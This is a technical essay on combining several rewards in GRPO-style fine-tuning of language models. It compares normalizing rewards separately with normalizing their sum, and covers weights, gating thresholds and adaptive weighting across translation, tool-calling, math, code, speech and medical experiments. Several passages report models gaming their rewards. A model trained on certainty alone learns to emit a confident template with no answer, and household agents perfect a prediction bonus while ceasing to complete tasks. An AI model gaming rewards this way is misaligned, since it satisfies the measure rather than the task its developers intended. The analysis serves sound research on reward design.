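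The win rates also reflect changes that neither reward measures. On Qwen in Japanese, both separate normalization and the undivided sum left accuracy and readability almost unchanged. Yet the judge preferred the new outputs to the original ones 88.8 percent of the time with separate normalization and 69.6 percent with the undivided sum.

Group size also affects the comparison. With two outputs per prompt, Sarashina scored 0.67 for accuracy and 0.77 for readability under the normalized sum, and 0.68 and 0.75 under separate normalization. With six outputs, it scored 0.64 and 0.87 under the sum, and 0.69 and 0.76 under separate normalization. In a group of two, separately normalized rewards with equal weights cancel whenever they rank the outputs in opposite orders, whereas the normalized sum follows the reward that differs more between the outputs.

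In another experiment, separate normalization mostly kept the model from changing. Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama to follow general instructions, using one reward from a learned preference model, which tends to give long answers higher scores, and another for staying close to the length of a reference answer. Normalizing the summed reward raised Llama's preference score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. With separate normalization, the scores were 5.28 and 0.42. The researchers consider it right to stay near the starting model when two important rewards conflict. However, the starting model already had nearly the same scores, and anyone who values a preference point at more than a sixth of a length point would prefer the summed version.

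### Gains on both criteria

The experiments of Liu and colleagues pass the check the other way. The first is the tool-calling experiment, in which Qwen models trained on a correctness reward and a format reward for 100 steps, with four outputs per prompt. The researchers kept the settings of an existing GRPO recipe, which if anything favours the summed version. They repeated each run five times and tested the models on a public benchmark:

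| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, normalized sum | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, sum without division by σ | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, separate normalization | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, normalized sum | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, separate normalization | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Separate normalization improved both measures on both models. The smaller model also ended training with higher rewards for correctness and for format, so its raw total must have been higher. Normalizing the sum had therefore not produced the best policy, even at its own exchange rate between the two rewards.

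The most striking result in the table is the 0 percent for the version that doesn't divide by σ. Leaving out the division changes how much each group counts but not the exchange rate within any group. If the outputs in a group are about equally correct and differ in format, their totals are close together, and dividing by the small σ enlarges the difference. Without the division, groups with large differences in correctness count for much more. That may be why this version learned correctness about as well as separate normalization did but never learned the format. Whatever the cause, leaving out the division made a difference of 76 percentage points without changing how the rewards trade off within a group.

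GDPO normalizes each reward separately and also rescales the combined advantages over the batch, so comparing it with GRPO can't show how much of the gain came from the separate normalization.

The results in mathematics are more mixed. Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models for 500 steps on competition problems, with one pass-or-fail reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They tested each model on five benchmarks, which gives 15 comparisons. Models trained with separate normalization produced fewer overlong answers in all 15. They were more accurate in ten, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four. The table includes those four and the results on AIME, a difficult competition.

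| Model, benchmark | Accuracy, sum | Accuracy, separate | Too long, sum | Too long, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | 23.1% | **29.4%** | 10.8% | **6.5%** |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | 50.2% | **53.1%** | 2.1% | **0.2%** |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 54.6% | **56.9%** | 2.5% | **0.1%** |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, MATH | **94.1%** | 93.9% | 0.5% | **0.1%** |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, Olympiad | **60.2%** | 59.7% | 1.1% | **0.4%** |
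| Qwen3-4B, AMC | **85.2%** | 84.3% | 0.7% | **0.1%** |
| Qwen3-4B, Minerva | **52.4%** | 51.9% | 0.3% | **0.1%** |

The four losses in accuracy are all below one percentage point. If a correct answer and a short one are valued equally, separate normalization still does better in the two DeepSeek cases and worse in the two Qwen cases. The gains on AIME are larger, but AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.9 or 2.3 points is less than one problem. The smallest model's 6.3-point gain is nearly two problems.

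Part of that model's gain depends on when training stopped. Both versions learned within about 100 steps to keep answers short, and both lost accuracy in the process. Separate normalization recovered more of it, while the summed version began to deteriorate after about 400 steps. Stopping training at that point might have made the difference smaller.

Neither version was as accurate on AIME as the original models. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered 63.7 percent of problems correctly, and 71.3 percent of its answers exceeded the length limit. Training with separate normalization lowered accuracy by 6.8 points and reduced the share of overlong answers to 0.1 percent. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much long answers cost the user.

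In programming, adding a reward changed which criteria separate normalization improved. The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the share of tests its programs passed, plus a length reward that only fully correct programs could earn. Separate normalization raised the pass rate on all four benchmarks by 1.1 to 3.3 points, with little change in length. They then added a reward for programs that run without errors. With this third reward, the two methods' pass rates were within a point of each other, but separate normalization reduced overlong responses by 2.7 to 4.1 points and programs with errors by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

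The added reward lowered the pass rate on all four benchmarks under separate normalization, for example from 48.4 to 45.1 percent on Taco. Under the normalized sum, it raised the pass rate on three of the four. If the rewards are uncorrelated, going from two z-scored rewards to three lowers each one's correlation with the advantage from 0.71 to 0.58, so adding a reward reduces the influence of correctness. The lower pass rates under separate normalization are consistent with this dilution, but the rewards in this experiment are correlated, and these results alone can't establish the cause.

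### Matching the strength of the signal

The comparison in *Two is better than one* better isolates the effect of the order of operations. Its models train on mathematics problems without access to the correct answers, using the voting score and certainty measure described earlier as rewards. The two versions use the same prompts, random seeds and other settings. Both produce advantages with a standard deviation of about 1, so the signal is about equally strong and only the mix of the two rewards differs.

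On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model trained with separate normalization peaked at 73.0 percent and still scored 67.2 percent after 280 steps. The model trained with rewards added together before normalization peaked at 69.4 percent and fell to 46.5 percent. The test is a good measure of success because neither reward depends on its correct answers.

But the raw sum that lost was an extreme mix, because certainty dominated the gradient, and training on certainty alone is known to fail. The same model trained that way reached 72.9 percent accuracy after 40 steps but got nothing right from step 200 onwards, because it had learned to repeat a short, confident template without giving an answer. A raw sum with much less weight on certainty might have done as well as separate normalization. The paper uses equal weights throughout and doesn't study the effect of changing them.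 Each training curve comes from a single run.

Separate normalization alone did not keep training stable. Both versions in the comparison had an extra penalty on the tokens most responsible for making the policy too uniform. Without that penalty, the separately normalized run dropped from 56.6 to 1.1 percent between steps 240 and 260.

In speech synthesis, normalizing each reward separately shifted the trade-off between audio quality and speaker similarity in the expected direction. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a system to imitate a speaker's voice from a short recording. They rewarded similarity to the speaker, the accuracy of an automatic transcript and predicted audio quality, and divided each reward by its standard deviation over the batch before adding them together. Without this division, audio quality improved faster and speaker similarity more slowly,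 because the quality scores vary more. This confirms that the divisor acts as a weight, but it doesn't show which version is better, since each improved one of the two criteria faster.

Another approach avoids adding different rewards within a group by randomly assigning each prompt one of the three rewards and scoring its outputs on that reward alone. This worked, but the scores oscillated early on and rose more slowly than with the weighted sum of normalized rewards.

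### A search agent that stopped learning

The clearest reported failure of separate normalization is in Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching over several turns. Its reward had five components: agreement with the reference answer, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. In the version that worked, a gate made the rewards for good behaviour depend on a correct answer, and the algorithm normalized the combined reward.

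Normalizing the components separately seemed promising because it could distinguish a correct but poorly grounded answer from a well-grounded but wrong one. Verma tried four variants, and none beat the earlier version. The first normalized all five components and failed. The second used components that described the agent's search strategy and was unstable. The third added a gate and ran out of memory at about step 213 without learning anything. The fourth rewarded the marginal usefulness of actions within a budget and had learned nothing by about step 250.

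Verma blames correlated components. An agent that searches well tends to ground its answers well, but it also spends more, so separately normalized rewards can pull against each other and weaken the signal for correctness. The correlation formula for MO-GRPO shows how bad this can get. Suppose that correctness and grounding have a correlation of 0.5, that three rewards for economy have correlations of 0.5 with each other, and that each of the three has a correlation of −0.5 with correctness and with grounding. With equal weights, the correlation between correctness and the advantage is

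(1 + 0.5 − 3 · 0.5) / √3 = 0

while each economy reward has a correlation of 0.58. The agent would learn to search less and would get no consistent signal about whether its answers were right.

In this example the correlations do harm because every component has the same weight. Equal weights can set a very bad exchange rate when three of the five components measure effort in different ways. A larger weight on correctness would restore its influence, so this failure doesn't rule out separate normalization for correlated rewards.

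The evidence is also thin. Verma marks the best step of the first two variants as not measured, and memory problems cut the third short. The successful version combined its gated reward with a technique for keeping the policy varied, and the later variants changed both the reward components and the normalization. Verma concedes that separate normalization may suit tasks with uncorrelated rewards. The result is still useful to weigh against the published gains, since researchers seldom write up four failed versions of a method.

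### When dividing by the standard deviation does the damage

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (July 2026) traces a different failure to the division itself. Its agents carry out simulated household tasks and get a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step they also predict what they will observe next, and they get an extra reward, with a coefficient of 0.1, for improving these predictions. This extra reward totals at most 0.1 per attempt, or 1% of the reward for success.

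However, many groups contain only failed attempts, so the main reward is the same for every attempt. If other penalties also vary little, dividing by σ enlarges the prediction reward to the size the main reward would normally have, as it does with any small secondary reward. Lowering the coefficient doesn't prevent this, because σ shrinks with it.

The experiments support this. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages had magnitudes between about 7 and 9, with no trend, and the agents ended with success rates of 1, 0 and 1 percent, respectively. Values this large are possible because the algorithm normalizes over up to 200 steps rather than over the four attempts in a group. All eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and the usual division collapsed. In the household tasks, the agents became almost perfect at predicting what they would see but stopped completing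 tasks. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of agents without a prediction reward. Skipping the groups in which every attempt failed helped only partly.

These runs normalized a single total, so they are evidence against dividing by the group's standard deviation and not directly against separate normalization. Under separate normalization, a weight of 0.1 applied after z-scoring would keep the prediction reward small even when every attempt failed. (The batch-wise rescaling in GDPO could enlarge it again if most groups were of this kind.)

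In the tool-calling experiment, removing the same division prevented the model from learning the format at all. In both cases the division amplified a reward that would otherwise have had little effect, but only the format, not the predictions, was worth learning. Removing the division also had mixed results in translation, where it helped in Japanese but lowered Llama's win rate in Chinese from 33.2 to 28.3 percent.

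### A better rate or a better method

Comparing a raw sum with separately normalized rewards means comparing two exchange rates that nobody chose. If the model trained with separate normalization is better, the cause may be the new rate, in which case the designer could have gotten the same benefit by changing a weight. One could test this by training with separate normalization, recording the divisors, and then training again on a raw weighted sum with fixed weights that give the same average rate. The overall strength of the signal would also have to match, since the tool-calling results show how much it can matter. If the two models behaved alike, the average rate would explain the gain. If separate normalization still did better, the cause would have to involve how the rate varies between prompts and during training.

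Ichihara and colleagues came closest to such a control among these studies, in a translation run where they fixed each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance. This run was in effect a raw weighted sum, and separate normalization did only slightly better. This suggests that a suitable fixed rate provides most of the benefit, at least on this task. However, they estimated the constants from 2021 translation data and did not match them to the average rate of the separately normalized run.

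Ichihara and colleagues warn that normalizing with fixed statistics could make training unstable because scores differ between kinds of text. Llama's average readability score, for example, is 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts. The problem comes mainly from using a fixed mean, which would give most social media posts a positive advantage and most news a negative one. Subtracting each group's own mean and dividing by a fixed number would avoid this and keep the exchange rate between criteria constant.

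In a partial control in mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the normalized sum with four different weights on length, from 0.25 to 1. None gave better average results than separate normalization with a weight of 1, which had 68.8 percent accuracy and 0.2 percent of answers too long. The best accuracy with the sum was also 68.8 percent, but with 2.1 percent of answers too long.

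The length weight that would match separate normalization's exchange rate is probably outside the range the researchers tried. Suppose that 8 of 16 answers are correct and 15 are short enough. The standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and about 0.24 for length, so separate normalization makes a short answer worth about two correct ones. A raw sum would need a weight of about 2 on length to do the same, and the researchers only tried reducing the weight. A larger weight could well explain the drop in overlong answers. It is harder to see how a larger weight would raise accuracy, so the cases where accuracy and length both improved are the best evidence that separate normalization does more than change the exchange rate.

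Even that evidence is not conclusive, because the exchange rate can affect how well training goes. A model that learns the required format early may find it easier to learn correct tool calls, since its attempts are easier to interpret. A larger weight on format might then improve both rewards without normalization.

### Choosing the measure of success

When one method is better on every criterion, people with different priorities can agree that it is better. This is true of the tool-calling experiment and most of the mathematics results, although Liu and colleagues chose the criteria, including the 4,000-token limit. In *Two is better than one*, the purpose of the training is to produce correct answers, so there is little to dispute.

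Translation is different, because one version was more readable and the other more accurate. Ichihara and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's preferences as their main measure and acknowledge that they did not ask people for theirs. The judge considers accuracy and readability together, so its verdicts depend on an unstated exchange rate between them. It was surely right to reject English text in a Japanese translation, but when both versions are real translations, a newspaper and a service for people learning Japanese could reasonably want different rates.

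Wang and colleagues divided the three speech rewards by their standard deviations, then compared several weights for the audio quality reward. They chose 0.4, with 1 for the other two rewards, because a system that clones voices must above all sound like the right person.

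## Whether weights still express priorities after normalizing

The speech researchers could reduce the influence of audio quality with a weight of 0.4 because they applied it after dividing by the standard deviation. If they had applied it before, the division would have cancelled it. Weights can change the exchange rate only if they are applied after normalization, and even then the trained model may hardly respond to them. Defenders of separate normalization overlook these limits when they reply to critics that a designer who dislikes the resulting exchange rate can always set weights.

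### Weights that cancel

A positive weight applied before z-scoring cancels exactly, because of the invariance to rescaling that Ichihara and colleagues proved for MO-GRPO. Min–max normalization also cancels it, because the weight multiplies the scores and their range by the same factor.

Suppose that meeting an essential criterion earns 1.0 and meeting an optional one earns 0.3. If half the outputs in a group meet each criterion, z-scoring turns every pass into 1 and every failure into −1, so the two criteria count equally. If only 1 output in 16 meets the optional criterion, the gap between passing and failing it is 4.1, compared with 2.0 for the essential one. The optional criterion then counts twice as much, although the designer wanted it to count less than a third as much. (The tiny constant that implementations add to the divisor makes the cancellation slightly inexact, but this matters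 only when the standard deviation is close to zero.)

In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) trained models on medical questions with priorities of this kind. Each question has a rubric of 5 to 17 criteria, with labels such as Essential (1.0) and Optional (0.3), and a language model judges whether an answer meets each one. The standard version multiplies the raw scores by the priorities before z-scoring, which then cancels the priorities, as the researchers acknowledge in an appendix.

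RVPO itself replaces the average of the z-scores with a soft minimum:

A = −(1/k) · ln[(e^(−kz₁) + … + e^(−kz_K)) / K]

A is close to the average of the z-scores when k is small and close to the lowest z-score when k is large, so with a large k, doing very well on one criterion makes up for less of a failure on another. Montero and colleagues compared applying priorities before and after z-scoring. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 300 steps and scored it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions.

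| Method | Where the priorities enter | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized sum | Before adding | 0.221 | 0.102 |
| Separate normalization | Before z-scoring, so they cancel | 0.198 | 0.026 |
| Separate normalization | After z-scoring | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Soft minimum | Before z-scoring, so they cancel | **0.230** | 0.204 |
| Soft minimum | After z-scoring | 0.192 | 0.078 |

Each row is a single run, but Montero and colleagues also ran the versions with cancelled priorities on five random seeds. With separate normalization, those runs finished at 0.022 on average (standard deviation 0.026). The run with restored priorities finished at 0.213, far outside that spread, so restoring them probably kept the model from deteriorating. With the soft minimum, the runs with cancelled priorities finished at 0.152 on average (standard deviation 0.040). The run with restored priorities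 finished at 0.078, about two standard deviations lower, which is weaker evidence that the priorities did harm.

One reason for the difference may be that a soft minimum doesn't turn weights into a fixed exchange rate. Suppose half the outputs meet an essential criterion and half meet an optional one, with weights of 1 and 0.3 applied after z-scoring, and k = 2. For an output that meets both, failing the optional criterion would lower A by 0.53 and failing the essential one would lower it by 1.23, a ratio of 0.43 instead of 0.3. If the output already fails the essential criterion, failing the optional one as well lowers A by only another 0.07.

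The HealthBench scores also can't show whether the models learned the priorities. The benchmark has its own rubrics, so a higher score means better medical answers, but not necessarily answers that favour the training rubrics' essential criteria.

### The same weight in two places

TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, can apply weights before or after normalizing. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a documentation page from mid-2026, the default is "sum_then_normalize", which multiplies the raw rewards by their weights, adds them and normalizes the total. The alternative, "normalize_then_sum", is GDPO's procedure. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives the formula for this option, in which each weight multiplies an advantage that is already normalized. All weights default to 1.

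The library's own weights therefore survive under either setting, but they mean different things. Suppose that correctness scores have a standard deviation of 2 and format scores one of 0.4, and that the weights are 1 and 0.3. Under the default, a format point is worth 0.3 correctness points. Under the alternative, it is worth

(0.3/0.4) / (1/2) = 1.5

correctness points, five times as many. Someone who switches from one option to the other and keeps the weights has changed the priorities.

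A priority can also be set inside the reward function, for example by returning 0.3 for a pass instead of 1. The default preserves this priority, but normalizing each component separately cancels it. NVIDIA's *multi reward verification*, a guide to building training environments, avoids this problem by having the environment report each component along with a single overall reward, such as a weighted sum. Single-reward trainers such as GRPO use only the overall reward, so the weights hold, but these trainers can't normalize the components separately.

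Designers who use TRL can estimate the exchange rates their weights set between criteria, because the library logs the mean and standard deviation of every reward function during training. Dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its reward function gives a rough rate in points.

### Cutting the weight on length

Liu and colleagues apply weights after normalizing, so nothing cancels in their formula for GDPO. They tested whether such weights change a model's behaviour by training the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with a weight of 1 on correctness and four different weights on length. These are the results on AIME, where "too long" means over 4,000 tokens:

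| Length weight | Accuracy, sum | Too long, sum | Accuracy, separate | Too long, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight made almost no difference to how often answers exceeded the length limit. With separate normalization, fewer answers exceeded it at a weight of 0.5 than at 0.75, but the difference was small, about 4 versus 7 out of 480 answers (16 for each of 30 problems). Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then at most 5 percent of answers exceeded the limit, compared with 85.6 percent before training.

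Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty. Learning to stop before 4,000 tokens is much easier than learning to solve competition problems, so training maximizes the length reward first, largely regardless of its weight. To make the model prioritize correctness, a designer has to set the weights far enough apart to offset that difference, and Liu and colleagues warn that even this may fail.

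But a model that followed its weights might behave in much the same way. With the normalized sum and a length weight of 1, accuracy fell from 55.4 to 50.2 percent while the share of answers within the limit rose by 83.5 percentage points, a loss of about 0.06 correct answers for each additional short one. All four length weights are well above this break-even rate, so under any of them, shortening most answers increases the weighted reward. Shortening answers probably reduces accuracy by more than these figures show, because the training also taught the model mathematics, which hid part of the loss. The loss also varies between problems. Where a shorter answer is 40 percentage points less likely to be correct, it has the higher expected reward with a length weight of 0.5 on the raw reward, but not with a weight of 0.25.

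Normalization can also weaken the effect of a weight. When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, normalizing the summed reward cancels the weight on length, just as it cancelled the coefficient on the household agents' prediction reward. Normalizing each reward separately avoids this. But in the earlier example, where separate normalization made being short worth about twice as much as being correct, halving the length weight would still leave the two worth about the same.

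### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Liu and colleagues recommend gating when one objective is much easier than another. The easier reward rₖ pays out only if the harder reward rₗ reaches a threshold t:

rₖ stays as it is if rₗ ≥ t, and becomes 0 otherwise

The mathematics experiment gated the length reward, so an answer earned it only if it was correct. With a length weight of w, a short correct answer earns 1 + w, a long correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Without the gate, a short wrong answer would earn w. Gating therefore prevents a wrong answer from outranking a correct one, whatever the weight. This also holds under separate normalization, because a wrong answer and a long correct one get the same normalized score for length. In the earlier group of four outputs, where GDPO scored the short wrong answer above two long correct ones, a gate would reduce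 the length reward to zero for all four, so only correctness would count.

With equal weights and separate normalization, gating raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, which is higher than before training. The gain amounts to about one and a half problems out of 30. Accuracy also rose by 1.9 points on AMC and 1.1 on the Olympiad problems, stayed the same on MATH and fell by 0.4 on Minerva. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Early in training, correctness dipped only slightly, whereas without the gate it had dropped sharply while the model learned to write shorter answers.

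On AIME, the gated model is better if a correct answer is worth more than about 2.6 short answers. Under the equal weights that Liu and colleagues set, it is worse, because its accuracy and share of short answers add up to 145.4 points, compared with 152.9 for the ungated model. Gating replaced the objective with one closer to what the researchers wanted, rather than making training follow the equal weights more faithfully.

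They then repeated the weight sweep with the gate in place:

| Length weight | Accuracy, sum | Too long, sum | Accuracy, separate | Too long, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Lower weights now led to more overlong answers at every step, as a designer would expect. The increase was steadier with the normalized sum than with separate normalization, though Liu and colleagues describe it as steady under both. With separate normalization, nearly all of the increase came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.25 added less than one percentage point. A designer who wanted about 20 percent of answers to run long would have trouble finding the right weight.

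The gate also changes the exchange rate. Let c be the share of answers to a problem that are correct and s the share of those correct answers that are short. Before any normalizing, the average reward is

c + w · c · s

Raising s by one percentage point therefore adds w points if every answer is correct, but only a tenth as much if one in ten is correct. So brevity counts least on the problems the model gets wrong most often, which may be why gating increased the share of overlong answers by 12.1 percentage points on AIME but only 1.3 on MATH, where the model was right 94 percent of the time.

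A gate can also reward an answer specifically for combining correctness and brevity, which no weighted sum can do, as the earlier example with safety and helpfulness showed. Verma's most successful search agent also used a gate.

### What the threshold decides

A graded reward, unlike a pass-or-fail one, has no obvious threshold, so somebody has to choose it, and the choice can matter as much as an exchange rate. Suppose that, for the five responses from the start, helpfulness counts only when safety is at least 0.5. R then gets nothing for helpfulness, and P ranks first whether we add the raw scores, use min–max normalization or z-score them. If the threshold is 0.6 instead, P also loses its helpfulness score, and Q ranks first under all three rules. In this example, gating makes the ranking independent of how we normalize, but the threshold now decides between P and Q.

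Gating also rules out any trade below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, an answer that scores 0.59 for safety gets no credit for helpfulness, however helpful it is. Raising its safety score to 0.6 gives it the whole helpfulness score. Gating suits a requirement that an answer either meets or doesn't, such as compiling without errors, better than it suits a learned safety head, where a difference of 0.01 may be noise. If no output in a group reaches the threshold, the gated reward is zero for all of them, so the policy learns nothing about the gated criterion from that group.

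Developers used thresholds of this kind before GRPO became common. When Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, it had one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, both with scores between 0 and 1. Instead of adding them, it switched between them:

- If the prompt was one that Meta had tagged as likely to provoke unsafe answers, or if the response scored below 0.15 for safety, the reward was the safety score.
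- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

Meta made this choice before converting the scores to an unbounded scale and whitening them, which here means giving them a standard mean and variance. Since each response had only one score by then, whitening could not change the balance between safety and helpfulness. Meta whitened the scores to stabilize training and to balance the reward against the KL penalty.

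The threshold of 0.15 was a compromise between two kinds of error. On Meta's test set, it caught 55 percent of unsafe responses, and 89 percent of the responses it flagged were unsafe. A higher threshold would have caught more unsafe responses but would usually also have flagged more harmless ones.

Switching between the safety and helpfulness scores still meant comparing their scales. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 received a reward of 0.14. A perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 received only 0.05, so training would have favored the unsafe one. On tagged prompts, helpfulness did not affect the reward, so a bare refusal could score as well as a careful, safe answer.

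### Weights that change during training

A newer approach leaves the rewards ungated and adjusts the weights as the model learns. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAW* that once a model has nearly mastered a criterion, the remaining differences in its scores are mostly noise, and that separate normalization enlarges this noise until it counts as much as the signal from a criterion the model is still learning. They therefore weight each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation over the batch (its standard deviation divided by its mean).

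In the tool-calling experiment, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, when the format reward was only starting to rise. The method then moved weight from correctness to format, and the format reward reached its plateau sooner. Accuracy on a public benchmark rose by between 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points in all four comparisons. In a summarization task that a language model graded from 0 to 10, using the method on top of separate normalization raised quality from 9.10 to 9.35 and conciseness from 9.70 to 9.72. Both criteria improved, so the result is better whatever the exchange rate between them, but the gains are small. The figures average four evaluations of each trained model, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

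Combined with separate normalization, the method has a simple effect on the exchange rate. If the group and the batch have the same mean and standard deviation, multiplying the z-score by the coefficient of variation gives

(σ/μ) · (r − μ)/σ = (r − μ)/μ

so the mean replaces the standard deviation as the divisor. Consider again a policy whose answers are safe 99 percent of the time and correct 50 percent of the time. Z-scoring alone makes a safe answer worth about five correct ones. With the new weights, it is worth about half a correct one. This may speed up learning, but a designer who cares most about the last few unsafe answers would not want safety to lose influence just because such answers have become rare.

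He et al. suggest that designers can also multiply in fixed priorities. The coefficient of variation is the same for a reward and any positive multiple of it, so the priorities do not change the automatic weights. Giving safety a priority of 3 would make a safe answer worth one and a half correct ones in this example, but the exchange rate would still change as the policy improved. The experiments used equal priorities, so they don't show how well a model would follow unequal ones.

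The coefficient of variation also depends on where a scale's zero is, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They subtract the lowest possible score first, and for learned heads with no known limits they suggest subtracting the lowest score in the batch. Outliers can then change the exchange rate again. For the original five responses, mean helpfulness is 4.4 points above the lowest score and mean safety is 0.5 above it, so a safety point is worth 8.8 helpfulness points and P ranks first. Adding V, the nonsense answer that scores −10 for helpfulness, raises mean helpfulness to 12 points above the lowest score. A safety point is then worth 24 helpfulness points, and Q ranks first.
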